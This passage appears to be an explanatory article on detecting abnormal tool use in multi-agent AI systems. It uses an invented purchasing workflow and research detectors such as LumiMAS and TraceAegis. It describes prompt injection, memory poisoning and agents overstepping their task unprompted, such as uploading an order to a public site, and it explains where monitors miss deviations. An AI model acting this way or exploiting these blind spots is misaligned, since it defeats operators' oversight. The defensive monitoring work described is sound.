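# Detecting abnormal tool use and workflow deviations in multi-agent AI systems

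## What agents' traces record, and what counts as abnormal

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses a call to outside software and reads the result until the task ends. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share an environment and pass work to one another. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ChatDev, where agents write and debug code together. Wang, Li and colleagues note that multi-agent systems often do better than a single agent on the same task, but are more complex and can fail in new ways.

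Anomaly detection in these systems compares what the agents did in one run with a baseline, which is a description of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when the two differ. Dorothy Denning proposed the idea in 1986 for catching computer intruders. Unlike an ordinary program, which follows fixed code, an agent gets each step from a probabilistic model, so two good runs of the same task can look different. The baseline may be a set of hand-written rules or a model fitted to past runs, such as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce normal runs and reproduces odd ones poorly.

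### A purchasing system with four agents

In this invented example, a company buys its supplies through four agents, each with one tool. The lookup agent reads an employee's request (L). The catalogue agent searches the suppliers' catalogue for the item and its price (C). The budget agent checks that the department can pay (B). The submission agent sends an order file to the supplier's address (S).

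The workflow is the set of steps, and the order among them, that the designers intend for the task: L → C → B → S. The execution path is the order of tool calls and handoffs that a particular run took. A handoff is the passing of a task or message from one agent to another, and a normal purchase has three. Four runs depart from the normal pattern:

| Run | Execution path | What differs |
|---|---|---|
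| Skipped check | L → C → S | The order goes out with no budget check |
| Catalogue flood | L → C (400 times) → B → S | No earlier run called the catalogue more than 20 times |
| Misdirected file | L → C → B → S | The order file goes to an address that no earlier run used |
| Back-and-forth | L → C → B → C → B → … | The catalogue and budget agents keep returning the task to each other, and no order goes out |

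### What one run leaves behind

A trace is the time-ordered record of one run. It includes model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, results, timings and token counts (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Most tracing tools build a trace from spans. A span is a timed record of one operation, linked to the operation that started it, so the spans in a run form a tree.

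OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software monitoring data, sets conventions for what each span records. When an application invokes an agent, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for the agent's name and version, the model, the input and output token counts, the reason the model stopped and the type of any error. For a tool call, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and an identifier for the call. Recording the arguments and result is opt-in because they may contain sensitive information, and instrumentation should not capture prompts or model outputs by default either.

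That default makes detection harder, because in a trace without arguments the misdirected file looks like a routine purchase, with the same tools in the same order and similar token counts. The conventions still had "Development" status in April 2026, and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page points to a new repository for them, so the details may have changed since.

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample log of a failed refund. A planner agent splits the request into a policy check, a refund call and a verification. The policy agent finds the customer eligible but puts its explanation in a field named "reason", where the refund software expects "refund_reason_code". The tool agent then makes the refund call, and the software rejects it with error 400. The log records the error under the tool agent, although the mistake happened one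 handoff earlier. At that step, the log has only a warning that the policy agent's output does not match the expected fields.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods commonly record inputs, outputs, timings and execution context. Fewer record the agent's stated reasoning or permissions, and coverage of exchanges between agents is uneven. A typical purchasing log would show that the submission agent sent an order, but might well not show who had authorised the agent to send it.

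### Three levels of access

How much a detector can see depends on where it sits.

A gateway is a server that every call between the agents and their tools passes through. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a detector that uses only gateway logs, which record each tool's input and output and the order of the calls. They did this because confidentiality often prevents whoever monitors an agent from seeing its prompts or internal reasoning. All four abnormal purchases show up in these logs, provided that the gateway keeps the arguments of each call. However, Wang and colleagues point out in their log survey that someone still has to match each intercepted call to the agent and task behind it. If the four purchasing agents share one connection, any of them could have made the 400 catalogue calls. By contrast, logging built into the agent framework misses whatever happens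 outside the framework.

Full transcripts add the prompts, the model's outputs, the messages between agents and any reasoning that the model writes out. Google's commercial detector covers only agents whose telemetry includes prompt and response contents, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*. With a transcript, a reviewer could find out that the 400 catalogue calls followed from an employee's request for 400 prices. However, the model writes part of the transcript, so the evidence can include the model's errors.

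The third level is the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. Operators who run an open model on their own machines can collect these, as Wang and colleagues note in *Agent System Operations*, but customers who use a model through an outside service generally cannot. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) makes this objection to MindGuard, a detector that uses the model's attention weights (a measure of how strongly each part of the input bears on each part of the output) to work out which inputs a decision depended on. The paper's own detector uses only the tool-call data that an outsider can see.

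### Forms of anomaly

An anomaly is a step or run that departs from the baseline, whether or not it does harm. The data a detector has to read depends on the form of the anomaly.

| Form | In the purchasing system | What the detector must read |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The catalogue agent calls the submission tool | Agent and tool names |
| Odd arguments | The misdirected file | Arguments |
| Odd volume | The catalogue flood | Counts of calls or tokens |
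| Wrong order | The skipped check | Order of calls |
| Loop | The back-and-forth | Order of calls and handoffs |
| New link between agents | The lookup agent messages the submission agent directly | Sender and receiver of each message |
| Silent failure | Every call succeeds, but the order is for printers and the employee wanted printer paper | Contents, and the original request |

A silent failure is a run that misses its goal without raising an error. It is the hardest of these to find by conventional means because status codes and timings don't reveal it. Omissions are hard to find because a text search can't match something absent. *Insights Generator* (2026), a system that searches large collections of traces for patterns, instructs its searching model to predict the text that the missing step would have produced, search for that text, and compare the runs that have it with those that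 don't. For the skipped check, this means searching for budget approvals and then listing the orders without one.

Researchers do not agree on what makes a step anomalous in the first place. Liu and colleagues judge the path. For them a path P is normal if it passes a structural test and a semantic one:

Normal(P) = Struc(P) ∧ Sem(P)

Struc(P) holds if the tools and their order fit patterns from earlier runs, and Sem(P) holds if the steps make sense together. A path P is abnormal if it fails either test. In the paper's example, a clinic's triage agent fails the structural test if it calls a department's tool before looking up the symptoms. It fails the semantic test if it sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even if the order of calls is familiar. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress can go to either orthopaedics or psychiatry first, and both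 orders count as normal.

The other definition is based on the run's outcome. In *A Survey on AgentOps*, Wang and colleagues give a version drawn from earlier work on failure attribution. Let σ be the sequence of states and actions in a run, let f(σ) be 1 if the run completes its task and 0 if it does not, and let g(σ, i) be the same run with step i corrected. Step i is anomalous if f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1, meaning that the run failed but would have succeeded if that one step had been corrected. They find this too narrow, since problems can also begin in the instructions before the run or be discovered only after it, so they widen the term to any event before, during or after execution that interrupts the task or keeps it from succeeding.

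The two definitions give different results for the skipped check. If the department had the money anyway, the purchase succeeded, so the outcome test flags no step as anomalous, but the path test still flags the skipped check. The path test has an advantage for monitoring because it can be applied without knowing how the run will end.

### Causes

An anomaly's form is weak evidence of its cause. The misdirected file could be the result of a plain fault, such as the supplier database returning an old address. It could be the result of an outside attack, in which a catalogue page contained hidden instructions to send orders elsewhere. Or the agent may have exceeded its task without being instructed to, say by uploading the order to a public file-sharing site after the supplier's mailbox rejected it. The gateway log entry could be identical in all of these cases.

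Liu and colleagues trace anomalies to the user's instructions or to a tool's output, which may be faulty (a triage tool that maps "cough" to psychiatry) or deliberately manipulated. Their scheme has no obvious category for an agent that oversteps its bounds unprompted. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of risks from the security group OWASP, includes rogue agents (ASI10) as a category, alongside tool misuse (ASI02) and cascading failures (ASI08).

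One agent's error may also show up as a failure in another agent. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for anomaly detection in multi-agent systems, tracks errors through a workflow in which agents observe clues, solve them and update a shared state. With GPT and Claude models, misread clues often led to failures in later steps, especially the final update. With DeepSeek-R1, the failures were more spread out. So an alarm on the last step is weak evidence about which step went wrong.

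### Abnormal and harmful

Since an anomaly is only a departure from the baseline, a run can be abnormal without being harmful, and the reverse.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | A routine paper order along L → C → B → S | The same path, but the budget agent passes a private purchase as office equipment |
| Abnormal | 400 catalogue calls, because an employee asked for 400 prices | An order file with bank details goes to an unknown address |

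Wang and colleagues' *Agent System Operations* gives a similar example of a harmful run that looks normal. A reimbursement agent reads a receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and pays, and every step completes without error. However, the expense was a sightseeing tour, which the agent had classified as a conference activity. A detector that checks only the sequence of steps would miss this, but one that also reads the receipt might catch it. Whether a harmful run looks normal therefore depends partly on what data the detector can access.

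Many false leads come from runs that are abnormal but harmless. *MANTA* (2026), a multi-agent system with a built-in trace auditor, scans for fixed patterns such as repeated failing tool calls, or two agents issuing the same state-changing call. A match means that a known risk is visible in the trace, but the final answer may still be right. A right answer also doesn't guarantee that the steps leading to it were sound. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling traces step by step, opens with a multi-agent run that answers its question correctly. A scheme that labels only whole runs would count this run as a success regardless of what happened along the way.

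### Scoring a detector

Suppose the purchasing system has completed 1,000 runs, people have reviewed all of them by hand, and a detector has flagged some (these counts are invented too).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly abnormal | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly normal | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all runs that are truly abnormal: 100 / 1,000, or 10%.
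- Recall is the share of truly abnormal runs that the detector flags: 80 / 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of normal runs that it flags: 45 / 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged runs that are truly abnormal: 80 / 125, or 64%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71.

Precision and F1 depend on the proportion of runs that are abnormal, so scores from a test set with many abnormal runs do not apply to a system where they are rare.

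Most detectors give each run a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. AUROC, which doesn't depend on that threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two abnormal runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one abnormal and one normal run. The abnormal run scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

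None of these measures accounts for time. Detection delay is the number of steps, or the time, between the first abnormal act and the alarm. If the catalogue flood becomes abnormal at call 21 and the alarm comes at call 60, the delay is 39 calls, which wastes some money but does little other harm. In the skipped-check example, the first abnormal act is the order itself, so an alarm even one step later is too late to stop it.

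In *Agent System Operations*, Wang and colleagues ran 32 small tasks three times each and planted one bad decision, such as updating the wrong customer's order, in 72 of the 96 runs. Without any intervention, 25% of runs ended in the correct state and 50% avoided unsafe operations. Repairing failed runs after they ended raised the share with a correct final state to 99%, but the share that avoided unsafe operations stayed at 50% because a later fix could not undo what the agent had already done. When a detector monitored runs and interrupted them, 87.5% avoided unsafe operations.

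The detector caught all 72 planted faults and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean runs. This is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers planted the faults themselves, and a detector that raises false alarms on 10% of clean runs would still have about an 8% chance of raising none in 24 independent runs. The difference between repair and interruption is better supported. Some runs failed even with interruption, and in those the agent had done something irreversible before the monitor's next checkpoint.

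## The case for learning normal behaviour from past runs

Nobody can list in advance every way a group of agents might go wrong. The designers of the purchasing system could write a rule against skipping the budget check, but they would probably not think to write one against uploading an order to a public file-sharing site. Examples of normal behaviour are much easier to get, since the system produces them every day. The proposal is therefore to record many good runs, fit a description to them and flag any new run that does not match.

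The proposal assumes that good runs resemble one another closely enough for a description to fit them, and that bad runs differ from them in some way that the trace records. Both assumptions held up well in early experiments on ordinary programs, but the evidence for agents is more mixed.

### From users' habits to system calls

Denning's intrusion-detection model, published in a journal in 1987, kept a profile of each user's past activity on a computer. It compared each new log entry with that user's profile, reported anomalies and updated the profile as needed. The model did not depend on the type of intrusion, so in principle it could catch an attack that nobody had seen before.

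People change their habits, so Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of users. They chose programs with full administrator rights, because these can do the most damage and their behaviour is limited and fairly stable. For each program they recorded the system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for instance to open or read a file. A system call is roughly like an agent's tool call, because both are points at which a computation acts on something outside itself.

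The method first builds a database from good runs. It slides a window along each trace and records, for each call, which calls came one place later, two places later and so on, up to k places. To check a new trace, it calculates the share of the trace's pairs that are missing from the database. A trace of L calls has k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. In the paper's example, L is 8 and k is 3, which makes 18 pairs. Replacing one call in the middle of that trace produces 4 mismatches, or 22%, because each call belongs to several pairs.

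Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a Unix mail program. They sent 112 artificial messages that varied in features such as length, content and forwarding, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the resulting database had only about 1,500 distinct entries. Its small size matters because a database containing every possible sequence could never flag anything. They estimated that it covered about one in two million of the possible patterns, but called the figure somewhat misleading because sendmail could probably never produce most of the rest. When they checked other programs, such as a file-transfer program and a web server, against the sendmail database, roughly 5% to 32% of the sequences were abnormal. The method also detected several common intrusions through sendmail and lpr, a printing program. They left open how many mismatches should raise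 an alarm.

Later studies differed in how they collected runs, what they learned from them and how they responded to alarms. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour both by exercising a program artificially and by tracing its use by real people. *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection* (1997) applied machine learning to normal and abnormal sendmail runs to try to generalise beyond the stored sequences, and separated all the abnormal runs in its test set from the normal ones. Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, built a detector into the Linux kernel that slowed down programs behaving unusually, so a false alarm delayed a legitimate program but did not kill it.

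### Pairs of calls in the purchasing system

The same method works on tool calls. With k = 1, the database holds only adjacent pairs, and the usual path L → C → B → S gives LC, CB and BS. A run that skips the budget check, L → C → S, contains LC and CS. No good run contained CS, so half of this run's pairs are mismatches. The back-and-forth between the catalogue and budget agents contains BC, which is also new.

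This method misses the catalogue flood and the misdirected file. Some good runs searched the catalogue several times in a row, so the pair CC is in the database, and 400 consecutive catalogue calls contain only that pair, repeated 399 times. The misdirected file differs from a good run only in an argument. Forrest and colleagues deliberately ignored the arguments that programs passed in their calls, to see how well the simplest description would work, and they accepted that it might miss some intrusions.

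A database of this kind also includes any mistakes in the runs used to build it. If one recorded purchase skipped the budget check and nobody noticed, CS would count as normal. Artificial runs reduce this risk because their designers control what happens in them, but these runs may leave out things that real employees do.

### How LumiMAS scores a run

To catch the flood, a detector has to know how much each agent did as well as the order of its actions. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for multi-agent systems that combines measurements of each agent's work with the text the agents write.

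LumiMAS starts with an event log. For a purchase, the log would open with the start of the application. Each of the four agents would then have a start event, an event for every model call and tool call, and a finish event. Errors get their own events. The event types are the same whichever toolkit developers use to build the agents.

LumiMAS uses this log to compute 35 numbers for each agent execution, which is one agent's work from start to finish. They include the execution's duration, the longest gap between steps, token counts, the number of different tools used, the share of tool calls that succeeded, the number of consecutive repeated actions and the length of the final output. A normal purchase produces four lists of 35 numbers. The catalogue flood would probably stand out in the catalogue agent's duration, token counts and repeated actions.

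The second input is the text the agents' models output. A small language model turns each output into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An agent that starts writing about something new can therefore look abnormal even if its timings and token counts are ordinary. The misdirected file might still go undetected, because a new address is only a few characters in a longer text and may barely change the embedding.

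Each input then goes to its own autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers and a decoder is trained to rebuild the input from that list. LumiMAS uses an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and retains information about earlier items, so the result depends on the order of the agents as well as what each one did. A third, simpler autoencoder joins the two short lists and is trained to rebuild them. For a trip-planning application, the short lists had 64 and 32 numbers, and the third autoencoder compressed the combined 96 numbers into 80.

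Training adjusts each network until it rebuilds good runs as accurately as possible. If x is an input of d numbers and x′ is the rebuilt version, the reconstruction error is

error = (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The same error serves as the anomaly score. The method works because the short list can't hold every detail of a run, so training favours shortcuts that work for good runs. Suppose every good run uses two thousand tokens per model call. The encoder then needs to keep only the number of calls, because the decoder can double it to get the number of tokens in thousands. A good run with 4 calls and 8 thousand tokens comes back as (4, 8), with an error of 0. An abnormal run with 4 calls and 20 thousand tokens also comes back as (4, 8), so its error is (0² + 12²)/2 = 72.

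This toy network can miss abnormal runs. It would perfectly reconstruct a run with 40 calls and 80 thousand tokens because it fits the doubling rule, even if no good run was ever that long. Real networks learn more complicated shortcuts and often reconstruct inputs far from their training data poorly. This helps detect strange runs, but nothing guarantees a large error on every one.

The last step is to set the error threshold above which a run counts as abnormal. Solomon and colleagues used a validation set of 200 runs for each application, half of them abnormal, and chose the threshold with the highest F1 on that set.

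### Results on provoked failures

Solomon and colleagues simulated over 2,000 good runs of each application and tested the detector on another 200 runs, again half abnormal. The main test used five applications built with a toolkit called CrewAI and covered seven kinds of failure:

- Three were direct prompt injections, in which an attacker added malicious instructions or false information to the input of a trip planner.
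- One was an indirect prompt injection, in which a web page lured agents writing an Instagram post into following one deceptive link after another.
- One was memory poisoning, in which the attacker put false information into a database that agents consulted when analysing home inspections.
- The last two were hallucinations (made-up facts) and biased answers, which the researchers provoked with applications designed for the purpose.

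Over five repetitions with different random seeds, LumiMAS had an average recall of 0.768, a precision of 0.752 and a false positive rate of 0.267, so it missed nearly a quarter of the failures and flagged more than a quarter of the good runs. Its average F1 of 0.754 is modest, since a detector that flags every run scores 0.667 on a test set that is half abnormal.

Accuracy (the share of all runs classified correctly) varies widely between the failures, which the averages don't show. The table gives the accuracy of each version of the detector and of an LLM judge, a language model that reads what the agents did and decides whether it is abnormal. Guessing would score 0.5.

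| Failure | Measurements only | Text only | Combined | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.765 | 0.574 |
| Bias | 0.586 | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.907 |
| Direct prompt injection (average of three) | 0.713 | 0.815 | 0.802 | 0.705 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.547 |
| Memory poisoning | 0.523 | 0.715 | 0.477 | 0.797 |

The combined detector did very well on indirect prompt injection, with an F1 of 0.941, but no better than chance on memory poisoning. Injection changes the trace because an agent that keeps following deceptive links makes more calls, takes longer and uses more tokens. It also changes the order of events, and LogBERT, an older kind of detector that uses only the sequence of events in a log, did slightly better on injection, with an F1 of 0.960. A poisoned database changes none of this, because the agent still looks something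 up, gets an answer and writes its report as usual, and only the content of the answer is wrong.

Combining the inputs made memory poisoning harder to detect. The measurements carried almost no information about this attack, and the detector that used them alone flagged 75% of good runs. Adding them to the text seems to have obscured the useful information there. Averaged over the seven failures, the text-only version beat the combined one on every measure, with an accuracy of 0.771 against 0.750 and a false positive rate of 0.245 against 0.267. Without memory poisoning, the combined version is slightly more accurate. Solomon and colleagues also tried merging the two inputs before the autoencoder stage, which raised the accuracy on memory poisoning to 0.719 but lowered it on hallucinations from 0.765 to 0.677. An operator would therefore need some idea of which failures to expect before choosing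 a version, even though the method's appeal is that nobody has to know the failures in advance.

All of these agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. When Solomon and colleagues repeated much of the test with o3-mini, from early 2025, the combined detector's accuracy rose to 0.730 on memory poisoning but fell to 0.605 on hallucinations. They suggest that o3-mini's shorter exchanges gave the detector less text to work with. These are single runs, so some of the change may be noise, but it is still a reason not to assume that the GPT-4o mini figures carry over to agents on current models.

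### LumiMAS and LLM judges

The LLM judge in the table was GPT-4o, which received each agent's input and output and a list of failures to look for. Averaged over the seven failures, its F1 was 0.712 and its false positive rate was 0.403, so LumiMAS did better overall. LumiMAS also took only 0.057 seconds per decision, compared with 8.4 for the judge, and used no tokens.

The judge was much better at spotting bias, though. Biased and unbiased answers are about the same length and take about as long to write, so the measurements hardly differ, but a reader can recognise the stereotype. But on the Instagram application, the judge flagged 87% of the good runs. This is probably because its instructions described a hallucination partly as information not in the agent's input, and agents that write about products from websites get much of their material from outside that input.

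LumiMAS can also use a language model as a second stage. When the autoencoder flags a run, the model reads the log and assigns the run to one of six categories. If the category is "benign", LumiMAS cancels the alarm. Solomon and colleagues report that this cuts the false positive rate by about 60% on average, with a slight decrease in recall. In their test with the combined detector, the average false positive rate across the seven failures fell from 0.279 to 0.100, but recall fell from 0.763 to 0.676. The second stage therefore dismissed about one in nine of the failures that the autoencoder had caught, which is more than a slight decrease. The loss was largest on the attacks that the autoencoder detected best. For example, recall on the prompt injection that exhausts an agent's resources fell from 1.00 to 0.83.

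The second stage also removes most of the speed advantage, with the average decision taking between 6.6 and 12.7 seconds, depending on the failure. The classifier was better at recognising good runs than at identifying what had gone wrong in bad ones, and it often labelled attacks as hallucinations.

The 0.057 seconds is only the time needed to score a log. Some measurements, such as an agent's total duration and the length of its final output, are available only after that agent finishes. In the purchasing system, the final agent sends the order, so a score for the whole run would come too late to stop the order.

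### Baselines for each agent in production

Operators can apply the same idea to simple statistics without training an autoencoder. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of metrics to establish a baseline for each agent. The metrics include how many reasoning steps the agent takes, how often it chooses each tool and escalates a task, and how many tasks it completes. Amazon's monitoring software then learns a band of expected values for each metric and flags values outside it.

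A fixed limit catches an obvious breakdown but can miss a gradual change, which is the argument for using learned bands instead. An agent that hands slightly more cases to humans each week, for example, may never cross the limit. AWS also recommends updating the baseline weekly for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones. Without updates, legitimate changes would eventually make every day look abnormal. The schedule matters because an update can also absorb a slow fault into the baseline.

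AWS suggests handling alarms differently by type so that people don't ignore them. Slow responses and other performance anomalies start an automated investigation, changes in an agent's behaviour go to a human reviewer, and anything that bears on security is escalated at once.

These metrics summarise many runs, so they show trends well but can easily miss single events. In 1,000 normal purchases with one call per agent, the budget tool accounts for 1,000 of 4,000 calls, or 25%. If one purchase skips the check, the share falls to 24.98%, which is inside any sensible band. If one purchase in ten skips it, the share falls to about 23%, which might well be outside the band. To catch a single skipped check, an operator still has to examine each run.

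### Where to put the threshold

LumiMAS's network learned only from good runs, but Solomon and colleagues chose the detector's threshold using 100 abnormal runs for each application. Someone therefore had to produce and label failures before the detector could make any decisions, although people often describe detectors like this as needing no labelled failures. Their test does not show how well the detector would do if nobody knew what the failures would look like.

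Choosing the threshold this way also affects the false positive rate, because F1 depends on how many of the runs are abnormal. Suppose a validation set has 100 abnormal and 100 normal runs. A strict threshold catches 65 of the abnormal runs and flags 10 normal ones, for an F1 of 0.74. A loose threshold catches 90 and flags 45, for a higher F1 of 0.77. With 900 normal runs and the same rates, the strict threshold scores 0.51 and the loose one 0.30. Tuning on the half-abnormal set therefore selects a threshold that would give an operator too many false alarms in practice. Some of LumiMAS's high false positive rate probably comes from this choice, and Solomon and colleagues note that users can adjust the threshold to suit their needs.

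An operator can set the threshold from good runs alone, without labelled failures. With 1,000 good runs kept out of training, a threshold just below the 50th-highest score gives a false positive rate of about 5%, as long as future good runs resemble past ones. AWS's bands rely on past behaviour in much the same way. But this method doesn't measure recall. A detector that has learned nothing useful can still have a false positive rate of 5%, so the operator needs some failures, either from past incidents or planted for the test, to check whether it catches anything.

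## The case for checking runs against an explicit workflow

An operator who sees a reconstruction error of 72 knows that a run was odd, but not what was odd or what to do next. An alarm such as "Order sent without a budget check" is much easier to act on. To raise one, a detector needs a description of how the task should go, either as a model of the whole process or as a list of rules. It can then name each departure from that description.

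Checking runs against an explicit workflow is often feasible because most of the agents that companies use follow a process. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found predefined workflows in 16 of 20 case studies. In one, an agent always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the order. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than 10 steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than 5. Teams restricted their agents on purpose, mostly for reliability. Agents have become more capable since then, so these shares may have fallen.

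### Aligning a run with the workflow

Long before companies had AI agents, they wanted to know whether their staff followed procedures. Process mining studies business processes through their event logs, and a branch of it called conformance checking compares those logs with a model of the intended process. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes this model as a set of rules that the process has to follow. Some techniques check these rules one at a time, and others replay each logged trace through the model or align the two. According to *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026), alignment is still the state of the art, and leading vendors of process-mining tools have built conformance checking into their products.

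An alignment pairs a trace with the most similar run that the model allows. *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, by van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, assigns a penalty of 0 to each step on which the trace and the model agree, and a penalty of 1 to each step that appears only in the trace (an extra step) or only in the model (a missing step). The best alignment has the lowest total penalty.

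In the purchasing system, the model is L → C → B → S, and the run that skipped the budget check is L → C → S. The best alignment has one missing step:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | L | C | – | S |
| Model | L | C | B | S |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Fitness converts the cost into a score between 0 and 1:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (worst-case cost)

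In the worst case, no step of the run matches the model, so every step of the run is extra and every step on the model's shortest path is missing. Here that makes 3 + 4 = 7 extra or missing steps, and the run's fitness is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86.

### A high score without the safeguard

A score of 0.86 is high for a run that left out the one step protecting the department's money. If the model allows a single catalogue search, a run that harmlessly searched twice, L → C → C → B → S, would score almost the same, at 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. The same problem appears on a larger scale in an example from van der Aalst and colleagues, who compare 1,391 reimbursement cases with a model that allows only one path. Just 455 cases followed that path, but the fitness of the whole log is still 0.8 because the other cases share many of its steps.

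One remedy is to penalize deviations at important steps more heavily. Suppose a missing budget check has a penalty of 10 and any other deviation has a penalty of 1. The worst-case penalty for the run that skips the check is now 3 + 13 = 16, so its fitness falls to 1 − 10/16, or 0.38. The fitness of the run with the double search rises to 1 − 1/18, or 0.94.

Even a weighted score can hide a skipped step if the run is long enough. Suppose the model allows any number of catalogue searches, and a run makes 400 of them and then orders without a budget check. The worst-case cost is 402 + 13 = 415, and the fitness is 1 − 10/415, or 0.98. An operator who relied on a fitness threshold would miss this run. The alignment still records the step as missing, however long the run is, so it makes more sense to raise the alarm on that step directly. *Control-flow anomaly detection by process mining-based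 feature extraction and dimensionality reduction* (2025) comes closer to this by using the cost of each activity as well as the overall fitness.

Fitness also depends on how strict the model is. If the model allows unlimited searches, the catalogue flood gets a perfect score. The misdirected file does too, because this model contains only the order of steps and no addresses. One lax model in the reimbursement example fits all 1,391 real cases perfectly, but would also accept a case in which staff decided on a request five times without ever examining it. An overly strict model that lists only the paths seen so far would reject any new path, even a sensible one.

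### Sources for the process model

Many organisations already have written operating procedures. *Compile, Then Page* (2026) presents a compiler that turns these procedures into programs an agent can follow, once someone has laid them out as a dependency tree. The compiler doesn't use a language model, and it worked on all 830 tasks in the study. These programs guide agents as they work, but a detector could also use them as process models.

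The alternative to an explicit workflow is to work out the process from past runs. *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) did this with 371 runs of a coffee shop's multi-agent ordering system. The resulting map shows how often the order agent passed work to the inventory agent (191 times) and to the customer service agent (66 times). Comparing the runs with the specification also revealed steps that the order agent had left out. The map alone could not have revealed them, since it contains only steps the agents took.

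### How TraceAegis recovers a workflow

TraceAegis, Liu and colleagues' detector that reads only gateway logs, learns from past runs but produces explicit rules that a person can read. It first gives each tool a level based on the earliest position at which any good run used it. In the clinic example, the tool that lists symptom keywords always comes first, so it is on level 1. The tool that recommends departments is on level 2, and the departments' own tools are on level 3. Patients can visit orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, so both departments' tools have appeared third, and TraceAegis treats them as interchangeable. The algorithm then goes back over all the runs and adjusts the levels until they are consistent.

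TraceAegis then splits each run into execution units, which are short sequences with one tool from each level. A run that visits orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units:

- keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics
- keywords → recommendation → psychiatry

This reduces the number of patterns to learn. The clinic has 18 departments, so a patient with two referrals could take 18 × 17 = 306 different routes, but those runs contain only 18 different units.

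Next, a language model turns each unit into a rule that pairs preconditions with an action, such as "knee pain → suggest orthopaedics". It merges rules that share a sequence of tools. If another patient went to orthopaedics with arm pain, for example, the rule becomes "knee pain or arm pain → suggest orthopaedics".

To check a new run, TraceAegis splits it into units and flags the run if any unit is unfamiliar. If the run passes this structural check, a language model performs a semantic check by comparing the run's details with the preconditions.

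TraceAegis can miss omitted steps. If the agent sends the patient with ankle pain and psychological distress only to orthopaedics, the run has one familiar unit, and ankle pain satisfies its precondition. The procedure doesn't check for the missing psychiatry visit, so TraceAegis would probably pass the run.

### TraceAegis in tests

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two agents they had built, the clinic agent and one that handles procurement requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent they produced 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. In half of the abnormal traces, the agent took a new path, for example by searching for sensitive files. In the other half, it took a familiar path but with the wrong content, as when a request for a supplier audit (a service) went to the equipment division. The table gives the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model.

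| | Clinic | Procurement |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of DeepSeek-V3 alone | 0.850 | 0.842 |
| F1 of TraceAegis | 0.965 | 0.932 |
| New paths caught | 141 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Familiar paths with wrong content caught | 148 of 150 | 130 of 150 |

In procurement, TraceAegis caught all 150 new paths with each of the five language models tested. It caught between 64 and 130 of the familiar paths with the wrong content, depending on the model. An operator with a weak language model could therefore rely on the structural check for a process like this one, but not on the semantic check.

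The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. That would mean about 10 false alarms in the clinic (3% of normal runs) and 21 in procurement (7%).

Splitting runs into units by level was essential. Without it, F1 in the clinic fell to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B, which is lower than the 0.667 from flagging every run. In one case, the language model had merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single muddled rule. Removing the precondition rules instead lowered F1 much less, to 0.908 and 0.892.

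Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The agent collects context, preprocesses it, analyses code, verifies its findings by running the code and writes a report. In a sandbox, the company's testers planted 140 anomalies in the agent's paths, and TraceAegis caught 132 (94%). In one attack, a configuration file in a public code repository led the agent to write its report before verifying anything. The paper doesn't report how many false alarms there were in this exercise, so the 94% measures only recall.

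These are good results, but all three agents follow a fairly fixed workflow, and people planted all the anomalies. The tests are strong evidence that the method works on such workflows, but they provide little evidence about looser ones.

### Bad runs in the training data

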